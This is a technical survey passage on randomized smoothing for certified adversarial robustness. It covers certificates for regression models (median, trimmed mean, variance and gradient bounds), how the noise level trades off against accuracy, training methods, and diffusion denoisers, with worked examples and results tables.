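Training noise makes both networks much less sensitive near the images, as expected from the gradient penalty. For ResNet-110, the upper bound does not reflect this drop and is useless for certification. The local estimates may be too low, since a search can miss the steepest change. Even if they are accurate, a slope of 27 would let an attack of length 0.04 move a class probability from 0 to 1, so a network can still be easy to attack after a large drop in sensitivity.

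The same paper extends the Lipschitz form of the certificate to base scores with a known Lipschitz constant L. For each average score, its theorem replaces 1/σ with the slope produced by a ramp in the worst position. With L = 4, σ = 0.12 and an average score of 0.9 in a two-class problem, the limit on the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) falls from 8.3 to 7.2, so the radius grows from 0.15 to 0.18. Delattre and colleagues find that this gain shrinks as the average score approaches 1 or σ becomes large.

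In an experiment on CIFAR-10, radii based on estimated slopes came closer than the standard radii to the accuracy measured under attack. This suggests that the smoothness of real networks explains part of the gap between certified and measured robustness. However, the attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly, so the measured robustness is probably somewhat too high.

They describe the new radii as approximations, because a search cannot prove an upper limit on the slope. The theorem also needs a limit that holds wherever the noisy copies fall. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.12 is about 6.7 units long, so even an exact limit on the slope within 0.15 of the image would not be enough. LiResNet's upper bound of 6 holds everywhere, if the software computes it correctly. Brau and colleagues warn that a common way of computing a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from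 below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. With L = 6 instead of 4, the theorem would enlarge the radius in the example by about 7 per cent.

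## Certified smoothing for regression models

A classifier's certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same under attacks up to a certain size. Almost any change to a regression model's input moves its output slightly, so a useful certificate can instead bound how far an attack moves the smoothed prediction, or give a minimum probability that the output stays within a tolerance chosen by the user.

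We can compare the methods using the example of a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 100. For one photograph, its outputs average 50 under prediction noise with σ = 0.5.

### Averaging a model with bounded outputs

Suppose that the base model's outputs always lie between l and u. Subtracting l and dividing by u − l gives a function with values between 0 and 1, so the Lipschitz result from the previous section applies. An attack of length r changes Φ⁻¹ of this function's average by at most r/σ. On the original scale, the smoothed prediction g(x) = E[f(x + e)] therefore satisfies

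l + (u − l)·Φ(z − r/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ(z + r/σ),

where z = Φ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)). Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give this interval in *Detection as Regression*, mainly to explain why they use something else.

In the age example z is 0, and an attack of length 0.25 has r/σ = 0.5, so the attacked prediction could lie anywhere between 31 and 69. For a prediction of 10, the interval would run from 4 to 22. The interval is widest in the middle of the scale. It depends only on the average, so it would be 31 to 69 even if every noisy copy gave exactly 50, because a base model that returns 0 on half of the noisy copies and 100 on the other half has the same average.

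If a model's outputs are unbounded, its average output under noise does not by itself limit how much an attack can change that average. Suppose a model returns 0 almost everywhere but 1,000,000 in a half-space that contains one in a million noisy copies of the input. Its average is 1. An attack of length σ towards the half-space makes the large outputs 87 times as common, so the average rises to 87. A larger output in the half-space would make the rise larger, without limit. Sampling would probably not reveal this, since 10,000 draws have a 99 per cent chance of missing the half-space. Certifying the mean of an unbounded model therefore requires a further assumption, such as a limit on the variance of its outputs.

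### Median smoothing

Chiang and colleagues replace the mean of the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input with the median. For any number y, the share of noisy copies with an output of at most y is the average of a function that is always 0 or 1, so an attack of length r can lower that share from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Now let y be the clean percentile at Φ(r/σ), the value that this share of the clean noisy outputs does not exceed. After the attack, at least Φ(r/σ − r/σ) = Φ(0), or half, of the outputs are still at or below y, so the median cannot be above y. The same argument from the other side gives

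clean percentile at Φ(−r/σ) ≤ median after the attack ≤ clean percentile at Φ(r/σ).

For r = σ, the median under attack lies between the clean 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. For r = σ/2, it lies between the 30.9th and 69.1st. If the outputs in the age example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 years, an attack of length 0.25 leaves the median between 47.5 and 52.5.

The bounds are exact for a linear regression. The 84.1st percentile of its noisy outputs is σ‖β‖ above the median, and an attack of length σ can move the prediction by exactly that much.

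Outliers do little harm because the argument depends only on how many outputs fall on each side of y. In the example with outputs of 1,000,000, the median and the 84.1st percentile are both 0, so no attack of length σ can move the median.

The median can be less steady than the mean, however. Suppose an age model returns 20 on 45 per cent of noisy copies and 60 on the rest. The median is 60, but an attack of length 0.1 could reduce the share of 60s to 47 per cent and make the median jump to 20. The mean is 42, and the interval for bounded outputs keeps it between 34 and 50. Chiang and colleagues point out that the jump has a benefit, since the median is always a value the base model can produce.

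In practice, the engineer sorts the outputs of n noisy copies and picks two of them as bounds, slightly further out than the theoretical percentiles to allow for sampling error. The engineer calculates this margin from the binomial distribution, which works for any distribution of the outputs. For r = 1.44σ and 2,000 copies, the upper percentile is the 92.5th, or about the 1,850th output, but 99.999 per cent confidence requires roughly the 1,900th. Beyond about r = 2.5σ, even the largest of the 2,000 outputs is not a safe bound at that confidence level.

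Chiang and colleagues used these settings, with σ = 0.25 and an attack radius of 0.36, to certify object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the objects in a photograph. They smoothed each box's four coordinates and label as numbers. A detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order change with the noise, so they first grouped the boxes by label and position and sorted them by location. They also removed most of the noise from each copy before detection. They counted a box as certified if, in the worst case, its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together.

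The detector YOLOv3 had an average precision (a score that combines missed objects and false detections) of 48.7 per cent on 5,000 test photographs. Smoothing with a denoising step reduced this to 32.0 per cent, and the certified average precision was 4.2 per cent. Without denoising, the smoothed detector's average precision was 9.5 per cent and the certified value was 0.4 per cent. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered the share of objects found by only 1.1 per cent, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that the certificate is probably very loose. However, the attack was fairly weak, with 20 steps and five noise draws for each gradient.

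### A probability of a valid output

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2025), in *RS-Reg*, certify a probability instead of an interval. The user chooses a tolerance around a reference value, and a probability P with which the output must stay within it. Whether an output is valid, meaning within the tolerance, is again a yes-or-no question. If a share p_A of the clean noisy copies give valid outputs, the output under attack is valid with probability at least P for every attack of length up to

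R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.52 if the user requires valid outputs at least 90 per cent of the time, and 1.16 if the user requires them at least 50 per cent of the time. The larger value is the same as the radius of Cohen and colleagues for a two-class classifier.

This theorem covers a single run of the base model on an input with fresh Gaussian noise. It does not cover the base model without noise, or the average of many runs. The average can fall outside the tolerance even when most individual outputs are valid. For example, if the reference age is 50 and the tolerance is 5 years, 90 per cent of outputs could be 55, which is valid, and the other 10 per cent could be 100. The average would then be off by 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 years.

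Rekavandi and colleagues certify the average over noisy runs only for models with bounded outputs, using a result that holds for large samples. When the known output bounds are loose, the certified radius for the average can be smaller than that for a single noisy run.

### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean discards a fraction α of the outputs at each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) use the trimmed mean in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* to remove the need for bounded outputs.

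Their certificate covers the smoothed model and accounts for the randomness of its finite sample. Suppose that each of n noisy outputs is valid with probability at least q under attack. If no more than αn outputs are invalid, trimming removes all of them, and the average of the remaining outputs is valid. If more are invalid, they conservatively count the trimmed mean as invalid. The trimmed mean is therefore valid with at least the binomial probability of αn or fewer invalid outputs.

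With n = 50 and q = 0.9, this gives 94 per cent for α = 0.15 and 99 per cent for α = 0.2. But α = 0.1 gives only 62 per cent, less than the 90 per cent for a single run, because it leaves too little margin for chance variation. With no trimming, the guarantee falls to 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5 per cent.

To find the radius, the engineer works backwards from P to the q that the trimmed mean needs, then substitutes q for P in the single-run formula. For n = 10, α = 0.35 and P = 0.8, q is about 0.67, so the radius grows by about 0.4σ.

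Rekavandi and colleagues tested the method on a system that works out where a camera stood from the photograph it took, using three scenes from the Cambridge Landmarks dataset:

| Scene | Images | σ | Tolerance | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Court | 760 | 0.05 | 5 m | 80% |
| King's College | 343 | 0.08 | 1 m | 80% |
| St Mary Church | 530 | 0.1 | 5 m | 90% |

Each image's score was its position error, plus 1.5 metres if the attack was larger than the certified radius. The median score was lower for the trimmed mean than for the base model in all three scenes and at every attack size. At Great Court, the trimmed mean did about as well as the plain average did in *RS-Reg*, but the plain average needed a much wider tolerance. Some images had no certificate, typically because of poor light, an awkward angle or an obstructed view.

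These certificates are weaker than they look. In this experiment, the estimate of p_A came from 100 noisy copies at 75 per cent confidence, compared with 99.9 per cent in the work of Cohen and colleagues. The radii were also small, and at Great Court none could exceed about 0.09 even if all 100 outputs were valid. The 1.5-metre penalty is only a convention, since an attack beyond the radius could cause a much larger error.

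Zhang and Frank also object to the reference value in both methods. A user receives the smoothed prediction, but the tolerance surrounds a fixed value, such as the base model's prediction or the true answer. If the tolerance were centred on a smoothed prediction calculated from the noisy copies used to estimate p_A, the centre would depend on those draws and the estimate would be invalid. Counting the valid outputs on fresh draws would remove this problem, as it does in CERTIFY.

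### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank return to the mean and certify that it moves by at most a tolerance τ from its own value at the original input. They start with the variance C of the base model's outputs under noise. An attack replaces each noisy output's weight in the average with its weight times w, the ratio of the two Gaussian densities. The average therefore shifts by the covariance between the outputs and w, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The variance of w is exp(r²/σ²) − 1, so

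|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1).

Setting the right-hand side equal to τ and solving for r gives the certified radius

R = σ√(ln(1 + τ²/C)).

The gradient of the smoothed model makes this bound tighter. Let G be the gradient's length, and split the base model's noisy outputs into a linear function of the noise and a remainder. The linear part accounts for σ²G² of the variance, and an attack shifts its average by at most rG. The remainder has variance C − σ²G² and is uncorrelated with any linear function of the noise, so only the curved part of w can shift its average. The combined bound is

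|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ rG + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²).

For a linear model, the remainder is zero and the bound is exact. For other models, the second term grows only as r² when the attack is small, while the variance-only bound grows in proportion to r. In the age example, with a standard deviation of 5 years and G = 4 years per unit, the variance-only bound limits the change in the mean to 2.7 years for an attack of length 0.25, and the combined bound limits it to 1.8 years.

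If the outputs also have known limits, Zhang and Frank add those limits and the value of the mean to the calculation. They prove that the worst base model varies only along the gradient. Finding it is therefore a one-dimensional problem rather than a search over functions of hundreds or thousands of inputs, though it has to be solved numerically.

The formulas use only the length of the gradient, so there is no need to estimate every component, which would take far too many samples. Zhang and Frank estimate G² and C from the same noisy copies and use approximate confidence intervals based on the normal distribution. They acknowledge that these intervals have no strict guarantee for a finite sample. For unbounded outputs, no sampling method could provide one without further assumptions. For example, the model whose output differs from its usual value one time in a million has a variance of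 about a million, but a sample of 10,000 outputs would usually have a variance of zero.

### Comparing the certificates

The methods differ in what they assume and in which model they cover:

| Method | Assumption about outputs | What stays within bounds under attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, known range | Known lower and upper limits | Mean of the noisy outputs | Enough noisy copies to estimate the mean |
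| Median | None | Median of the noisy outputs | 2,000 runs per image in object detection |
| *RS-Reg*, single run | None | One noisy run of the base model, with probability P | One run per prediction, more to certify |
| *RS-Reg*, average | Known limits, large sample | Average of the noisy outputs, with probability P | Many runs per prediction |
| Trimmed mean | None | Trimmed mean of n noisy outputs, with probability P | 10 runs per prediction and 100 to certify, for camera positions |
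| Mean, variance and gradient | Finite variance, or known limits for a tighter bound | Mean of the noisy outputs | 5,000 runs on synthetic functions and faces |

The certified radii can be worked out for the age example if we ignore sampling error and assume that the outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years:

| Certificate | Radius for a tolerance of 5 years | Radius for a tolerance of 2 years |
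|---|---|---|
| Mean, range only | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Mean, variance | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Mean, variance and gradient | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Trimmed mean, best case | 0.24 | None |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Even in the trimmed mean's best case, with a very large sample and α so close to one half that it is practically the median, its certified radius is less than half that from the percentile bounds. The proof for the trimmed mean combines the invalid outputs on both sides of the tolerance and allows for all of them being on the same side, whereas the percentile bounds treat each side separately. With a tolerance of 2 years, only 31 per cent of outputs are valid, so the trimmed mean gets no certificate, although the median has a certified radius of 0.20.

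The percentile bounds of 2020 therefore remain competitive with the later methods. In the age example, the gradient-based bound gives the largest radius when the tolerance is small, and the percentile bounds give the largest when it is large. Zhang and Frank's main experiments compare their method with the trimmed mean but not with the percentile bounds. Rekavandi and colleagues describe the analysis by Chiang and colleagues as relying on rescaled classifier outputs, but only the interval for bounded means does so.

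### Experiments with angles and ages

Zhang and Frank first used three synthetic functions for which they could compute the true answer: a quadratic bowl, a function that is flat on one side and rises steadily on the other, and two plateaus joined by a narrow slope. They certified ten points on each, using the best noise level for each method. The variance and gradient bound gave a larger average radius than the trimmed mean in every case. On the bowl with a tolerance of 0.5, the radius was only 8 per cent larger (0.250 compared with 0.231). On the two plateaus it was about 2.4 times as large.

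The next test used a network that estimates how far someone has rotated a handwritten digit from MNIST. The tolerance was 10 degrees, and a hundred digits gave these results:

| Certificate | Best σ | Average radius | Accurate and certified at radius 0.15 | Accurate and certified at radius 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and known limits | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% | 1% |
| Mean, variance, gradient and known limits | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% | 54% |
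| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% | 7% |

The gradient more than doubled the average radius and allowed much heavier noise. At σ = 0.5 and above, the trimmed mean certified nothing. Heavy noise spreads the individual outputs so widely that too few fall within 10 degrees, even where their average hardly changes. All of these radii are tiny compared with the average l2 norm of an MNIST image.

In the third test, a pretrained network estimated the ages of 100 faces, with a tolerance of 6 years. The average certified radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for the trimmed mean, which certified no radius above zero for 59 of the faces. The trimmed mean still had the larger radius on 24 faces, usually only slightly.

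Zhang and Frank chose the noise level that gave the largest average radius. This criterion is risky for age prediction, because a smoothed model that returned nearly the same age for every face would have a very large radius. The radii therefore mean little without the model's accuracy. Zhang and Frank also allowed outputs from −116 to 116, although the ages ran from 0 to 116. Subtracting 58 from every output would have halved the allowed range without changing the problem, and could only have made the radii larger.

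The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the "success probability" that Zhang and Frank set to 0.9 for every method has two meanings. For the trimmed mean it is the required probability of a valid output, but for their own method it is the statistical confidence in the certificate, so up to one in ten of their certificates could be wrong.

Zhang and Frank checked for wrong certificates by attacking the smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5, this time with 95 per cent confidence intervals. For 18 of the 100 digits, they found no successful attack of length up to 5. For the other 82, the shortest successful attack they found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. Two attacks succeeded inside the certified radius, one at only 0.39 times that radius. They attribute both to estimation error and note that 2 per cent is within the expected failure rate. But a search can miss successful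 attacks, so the true number of wrong certificates may be higher.

### Predicting the paths of vehicles

Some applications use smoothing without computing a certificate. A self-driving car has to predict where other vehicles will go, and another driver could mislead it by driving slightly differently beforehand. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) averaged the predictions from 20 noisy copies of the other vehicle's past path.

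They added noise either to the recorded positions or to the control inputs, such as acceleration, from which they then recalculated a path that a real vehicle could follow. They tested two prediction models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on recordings from German roundabouts (rounD) and on left turns in a driving simulator (L-GAP). The attacks changed the past path by up to a set distance and also kept it physically possible. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths, with noise of σ = 0.25 metres or its equivalent for control inputs:

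| Data and model | Smoothing | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rounD, Trajectron++ | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | Controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| rounD, ADAPT | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| rounD, ADAPT | Controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
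| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | Positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | None | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | Controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

Smoothing helped most with Trajectron++ on the roundabout data, where the base model was most fragile. It also tripled that model's error without an attack, so the conclusion that smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, does not hold there. On L-GAP, smoothing barely helped the same model.

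Poorly chosen noise could greatly increase a model's error. When Schumann and colleagues smoothed Trajectron++'s controls only at prediction, with σ equivalent to 1 metre, its error on the roundabouts under the smallest attack rose from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. The best settings differed between models, so an engineer would have to test them for each one. The results are also specific to these attacks.

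### Scoring the quality of images

Adding noise at prediction time is awkward for image quality assessment, because noise is one of the defects the model is meant to detect. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (*FS-IQA*, 2025) compared the mean, trimmed mean and median on models that score photographs for quality. They also tried adding noise to the features a network extracts from the image, instead of to the image.

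The figures below are the rank correlations between human ratings and the smoothed scores of three models that score photographs without a reference image. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Smoothing method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, trimmed mean or median | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Median, after denoising | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
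| Median, with a denoiser trained for this task | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Median, with noise on the features | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The choice between mean, trimmed mean and median made no visible difference. Shumitskaya and colleagues suggest that these models produce few outliers under noise because their training data already include noisy images. Removing the noise before scoring had a much larger effect.

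The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because its σ refers to 512 features scaled between 0 and 1, not to pixels. Adding noise to the features takes much less computation, because the network extracts them once and only a small final module runs on the 2,000 noisy copies. A score took 33 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for the methods with a denoiser. Calculating the certificate as well raised the time to 6.9 seconds.

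However, the certificate's percentile bounds apply to changes in the features, not to the pixel changes an attacker makes. To convert feature changes into pixel changes, Shumitskaya and colleagues divide σ by the largest factor by which the network can amplify a tiny change to that image. This treats the network as linear around the image, so the method's radii are estimates, like those based on local slopes in the previous section.

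## How the noise level trades accuracy for certified radius

A larger σ can certify larger radii, but it also makes noisy images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet in 2019. Later methods certify far more images, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the same pattern still holds:

| Attack radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
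|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The row for radius 2.0 corrects an error in the paper's summary table, which lists σ = 0.50 and an accuracy of 57 per cent. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.50 cannot certify any radius above about 1.9, so the certified accuracy of 19 per cent must come from σ = 1.00.

An engineer who wants protection against attacks of length 3.0 therefore gets a classifier that fails on more than half of all unaltered photographs.

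### Why there is a best noise level

With two classes, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the winning label's share of the vote. Raising σ usually lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A). These two changes cancel exactly for a linear classifier, but not for a neural network.

To certify a radius of 0.5, the winning label needs 97.7 per cent of the vote at σ = 0.25, 84.1 per cent at σ = 0.5 and only 69.1 per cent at σ = 1. The lower requirement does not make up for the heavier noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 classifier's certified accuracy at this radius fell from 57.0 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 49.5 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 32.2 per cent at σ = 1.

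When the noise is too small, the number of samples limits the certified radius. Suppose a one-dimensional base model returns A within a distance of 1 from the input and B everywhere else. At σ = 0.1, the model labels practically every noisy copy A, but 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 3.8σ, or 0.38. The radius is typically about 0.89 at σ = 0.25, then falls to 0.83 at σ = 0.5 and 0.46 at σ = 1 because more noisy copies land in B.

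On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the best σ was about half the target radius: 0.25 for a radius of 0.5, 0.5 for 1.0 and 1.0 for 2.0. To certify a radius of twice σ, the winning label must get at least 97.7 per cent of the vote. Halving the target radius gives only a rough guide to the best σ, because the experiments tested just a few noise levels, each double the one before.

### Does the base model need noisy training data?

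Smoothing works poorly on a network trained only on clean images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, it was 41.4 per cent with training on noisy images and 0.8 per cent without it. On ImageNet, the figures were 45.4 and 0.2 per cent.

This benefit is not guaranteed. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) proved an upper bound on the difference in clean-data error rate between a smoothed classifier and the best possible unsmoothed one. The bound grows with both the training noise and the prediction noise. For some data distributions the bound is tight, and any training noise makes the smoothed classifier worse. An engineer therefore has no reason to expect a benefit without stronger assumptions about the data.

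In their analysis, whether training noise can help depends on the interference distance, which is roughly the average distance between separate regions of inputs with the same label. Training noise does only harm in one family of distributions where this distance is large, but it can help in another family where the distance is small.

Noise can reduce accuracy by shrinking an isolated class region. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line, with class A in a single interval of width 1 and class B on both sides. Smoothing a perfect base model with σ = 0.5 shrinks the interval classified as A to a width of 0.93. Training with the same noise shrinks the base model's own interval to 0.93, and smoothing then shrinks it again to 0.84.

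Now suppose that narrow stripes alternate along the line. Class A accounts for 95 per cent of the examples in 40 per cent of the space, and for 45 per cent of the examples in the rest. A perfect base model fitted to clean data returns A in the first set of stripes and B in the second. If the prediction noise is much wider than the stripes, B wins the vote everywhere, and the error rate is 65 per cent. Training noise blurs the stripes into a uniform mixture in which 65 per cent of the examples belong to A. The base model then returns A everywhere, and the error rate after smoothing falls to 35 per cent. Training noise helps here because it accounts for how reliable each label is, which a simple vote ignores.

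In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pal and Sulam found that noisy training helped, and they concluded that real images have small interference distances. They also got better results when they used different noise levels for training and prediction, although most engineers set them equal.

Their theory covers only two classes and the error rate on clean data, so it does not establish how training noise affects certified accuracy. It also assumes that training finds the best possible classifier. A real network trained without noisy images can give almost arbitrary outputs on them, which probably explains more of the gap between 41.4 and 0.8 per cent than the interference distance does.

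### How averaging loses accuracy

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to the kind of shrinking seen in this interval. Averaging over noise leaves a flat boundary in place but rounds off corners and shrinks regions that bulge outwards. In two dimensions, the tip of a right-angled corner moves inwards by 0.77σ. An interval narrower than 1.35σ disappears, because even at its centre most noisy copies fall outside it.

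This gets worse in higher dimensions for regions that are bounded in every direction. A ball-shaped region survives smoothing only if at least half of the noisy copies of its centre stay inside, which requires a radius of about 55σ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Smoothing reassigns images from classes with compact regions to neighbouring classes, so the loss of accuracy can be very uneven across classes.

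The base model can sometimes compensate for the boundary shift that smoothing causes. In the example with the interval of width 1 and σ = 0.5, a base model that returned A on a slightly wider interval, about 1.05, would give a smoothed classifier with the correct boundaries. Training with noise moves the base model's boundaries in the wrong direction here, which is a reason to train for the smoothed vote directly.

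Gao and colleagues point out that smoothing can produce fewer different classifiers as σ grows, a limit that no training can remove. With two classes, suppose one input gets 90 per cent of its votes for A and another gets 90 per cent for B. The Lipschitz form of the certificate implies that the two inputs must be at least 2.56σ apart, the sum of their certified radii, whatever the base model. If two photographs with different labels are closer than this, they can't both have such lopsided votes, and a sampling procedure is more likely to abstain on one of them.

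### Images with more pixels

The formula for R does not contain the number of inputs d, but d matters for attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to c, the change can have an l2 length of c√d. Certifying against it with the same vote share requires σ to grow in proportion to √d.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise, Gaussian or not, that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base model must have a standard deviation that grows at least as fast as √d on nearly every pixel, where d is the input dimension. Their lower bound grows more slowly for norms between l2 and ℓ∞, and does not grow with d for l2.

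Cohen and colleagues respond to the worry about dimension by arguing that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. For example, copying each pixel 16 times enlarges a 56 by 56 image to 224 by 224. A classifier can average each block of 16 copies, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4. The larger image therefore tolerates four times the σ and gets four times the certified radius. However, the same visible change also has four times the l2 norm, so resolution neither helps nor hurts in this example, even against an attacker who may change every pixel.

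Using heavier noise on higher-resolution images only works if the extra pixels repeat information. Heavy noise destroys fine detail, so the smoothed classifier loses the advantage of the higher resolution. Blum and colleagues' theorem shows how much noise the guarantee needs, but whether a classifier can stay accurate under that much noise depends on the images.

In 2019 results, randomized smoothing at an l2 radius of 1.0 certified 37 per cent of ImageNet photographs and 22 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. This fits the difference in image size, since an ImageNet photograph has far more pixels and a change of the same l2 length, spread over all of them, alters each pixel much less.

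### Training for a larger vote

Several methods keep the certification procedure unchanged and train the base model so that the top class wins the vote over noisy copies by a larger margin. Salman and colleagues train on adversarial examples made by attacking the smoothed classifier. MACER's training objective directly rewards a larger certified radius. Consistency regularisation penalises a network when its outputs on noisy copies of one image differ from their average, or when that average is spread over several labels.

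In *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2023), Jeong, Kim and Shin adjust the training objective for each image according to how often the network classifies its noisy copies correctly. They don't apply the worst-case part of the objective to images that the network usually gets wrong under noise, because those images are unlikely to have a large certified radius.

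Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, collected published results on CIFAR-10 and added their own. The entries are certified accuracies in per cent, and the best noise level can differ between columns:

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
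| Attacks on the smoothed classifier (Salman and colleagues) | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| MACER | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Consistency regularisation | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on denoised images | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on hard cases (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

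The 63.4 per cent for Salman and colleagues is higher than the 58 per cent given earlier, probably because it comes from a version trained with additional data. Better training raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by more than 15 percentage points with no change to the theorem, which means that much of the accuracy loss in 2019 came from how researchers trained the base model.

### Removing the noise before classification

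The models in the last three rows of the table use a denoiser, a network that removes noise from each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The denoiser and classifier together count as one base model, so the guarantee still applies, and an engineer can smooth an existing classifier without retraining it.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues proposed using a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise in noisy images, and it generates images by starting from noise and gradually removing it. To denoise a copy, their method finds the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the image accordingly, and subtracts the predicted noise in a single pass. Removing the noise over many steps would take longer and let errors accumulate.

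Hedayatnia and colleagues identify the weakness of this approach. If the noise in a copy is σε and the model's estimate is σε̂, the denoised image is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier therefore receives the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimate. In measurements on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ. A classifier trained on clean photographs may not recognise the denoised images.

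Carlini and colleagues found that training the classifier on denoised images helps. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further and look for noise that the denoiser handles badly. They draw a random noise vector, change it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, usually in a single step, and train the classifier on the denoised result. This resembles adversarial training, but it searches over noise instead of attacks.

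On ImageNet, certified accuracy in per cent compares with the 2019 results as follows:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on denoised images | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

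Denoising also reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images. Their classifier labels 79 per cent of clean photographs correctly at σ = 0.5 and 68 per cent at σ = 1, compared with 57 and 44 per cent in 2019. Part of the gain comes from larger networks; the denoiser alone has 552 million parameters.

A denoiser does not help where noise does little damage. On MNIST, the best method without one certified 99.0 per cent of images at radius 0.25, compared with 95.4 per cent for the denoiser method of Hedayatnia and colleagues. At radius 1.25, their method did better, certifying 92.0 per cent compared with 88.3 per cent for the best method without a denoiser.

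### How good the best results are

The figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues are among the highest reported in 2025 and 2026 from sampled votes. But the ImageNet results come from only 100 photographs, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around 74 per cent runs from roughly 65 to 82 per cent. Some of the differences between the rows may be due to chance.

With σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image, an image gets a certified radius of 3.0 only if the network mislabels at most three copies. The network met this standard for 29 of the 100 photographs, even though the noise had an l2 norm of about 388.

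*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 81.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 for its own method, but that method approximates the votes without bounding the error, so the figure doesn't belong in the same ranking. The paper also lists 78.4 per cent at radius 0.5 and 74.0 per cent at radius 1.0 for UCAN, which uses asymmetric noise (stronger in some directions than in others). The region this noise certifies is not a ball, so a single number for its size may not be comparable to an l2 radius. These second-hand figures are therefore weak evidence that UCAN outperforms the others.

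Newer methods have not removed the trade-off. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which spreads smoothing over many denoising steps, acknowledges that randomized smoothing still lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs to certify robustness against only small attacks.

### A noise level for each input

The best noise level differs from image to image, but trying several values of σ on each image and keeping the one that gives the largest radius produces an invalid certificate. The theorem compares the votes at the original and attacked inputs under the same noise, and the attack may change which σ the procedure picks.

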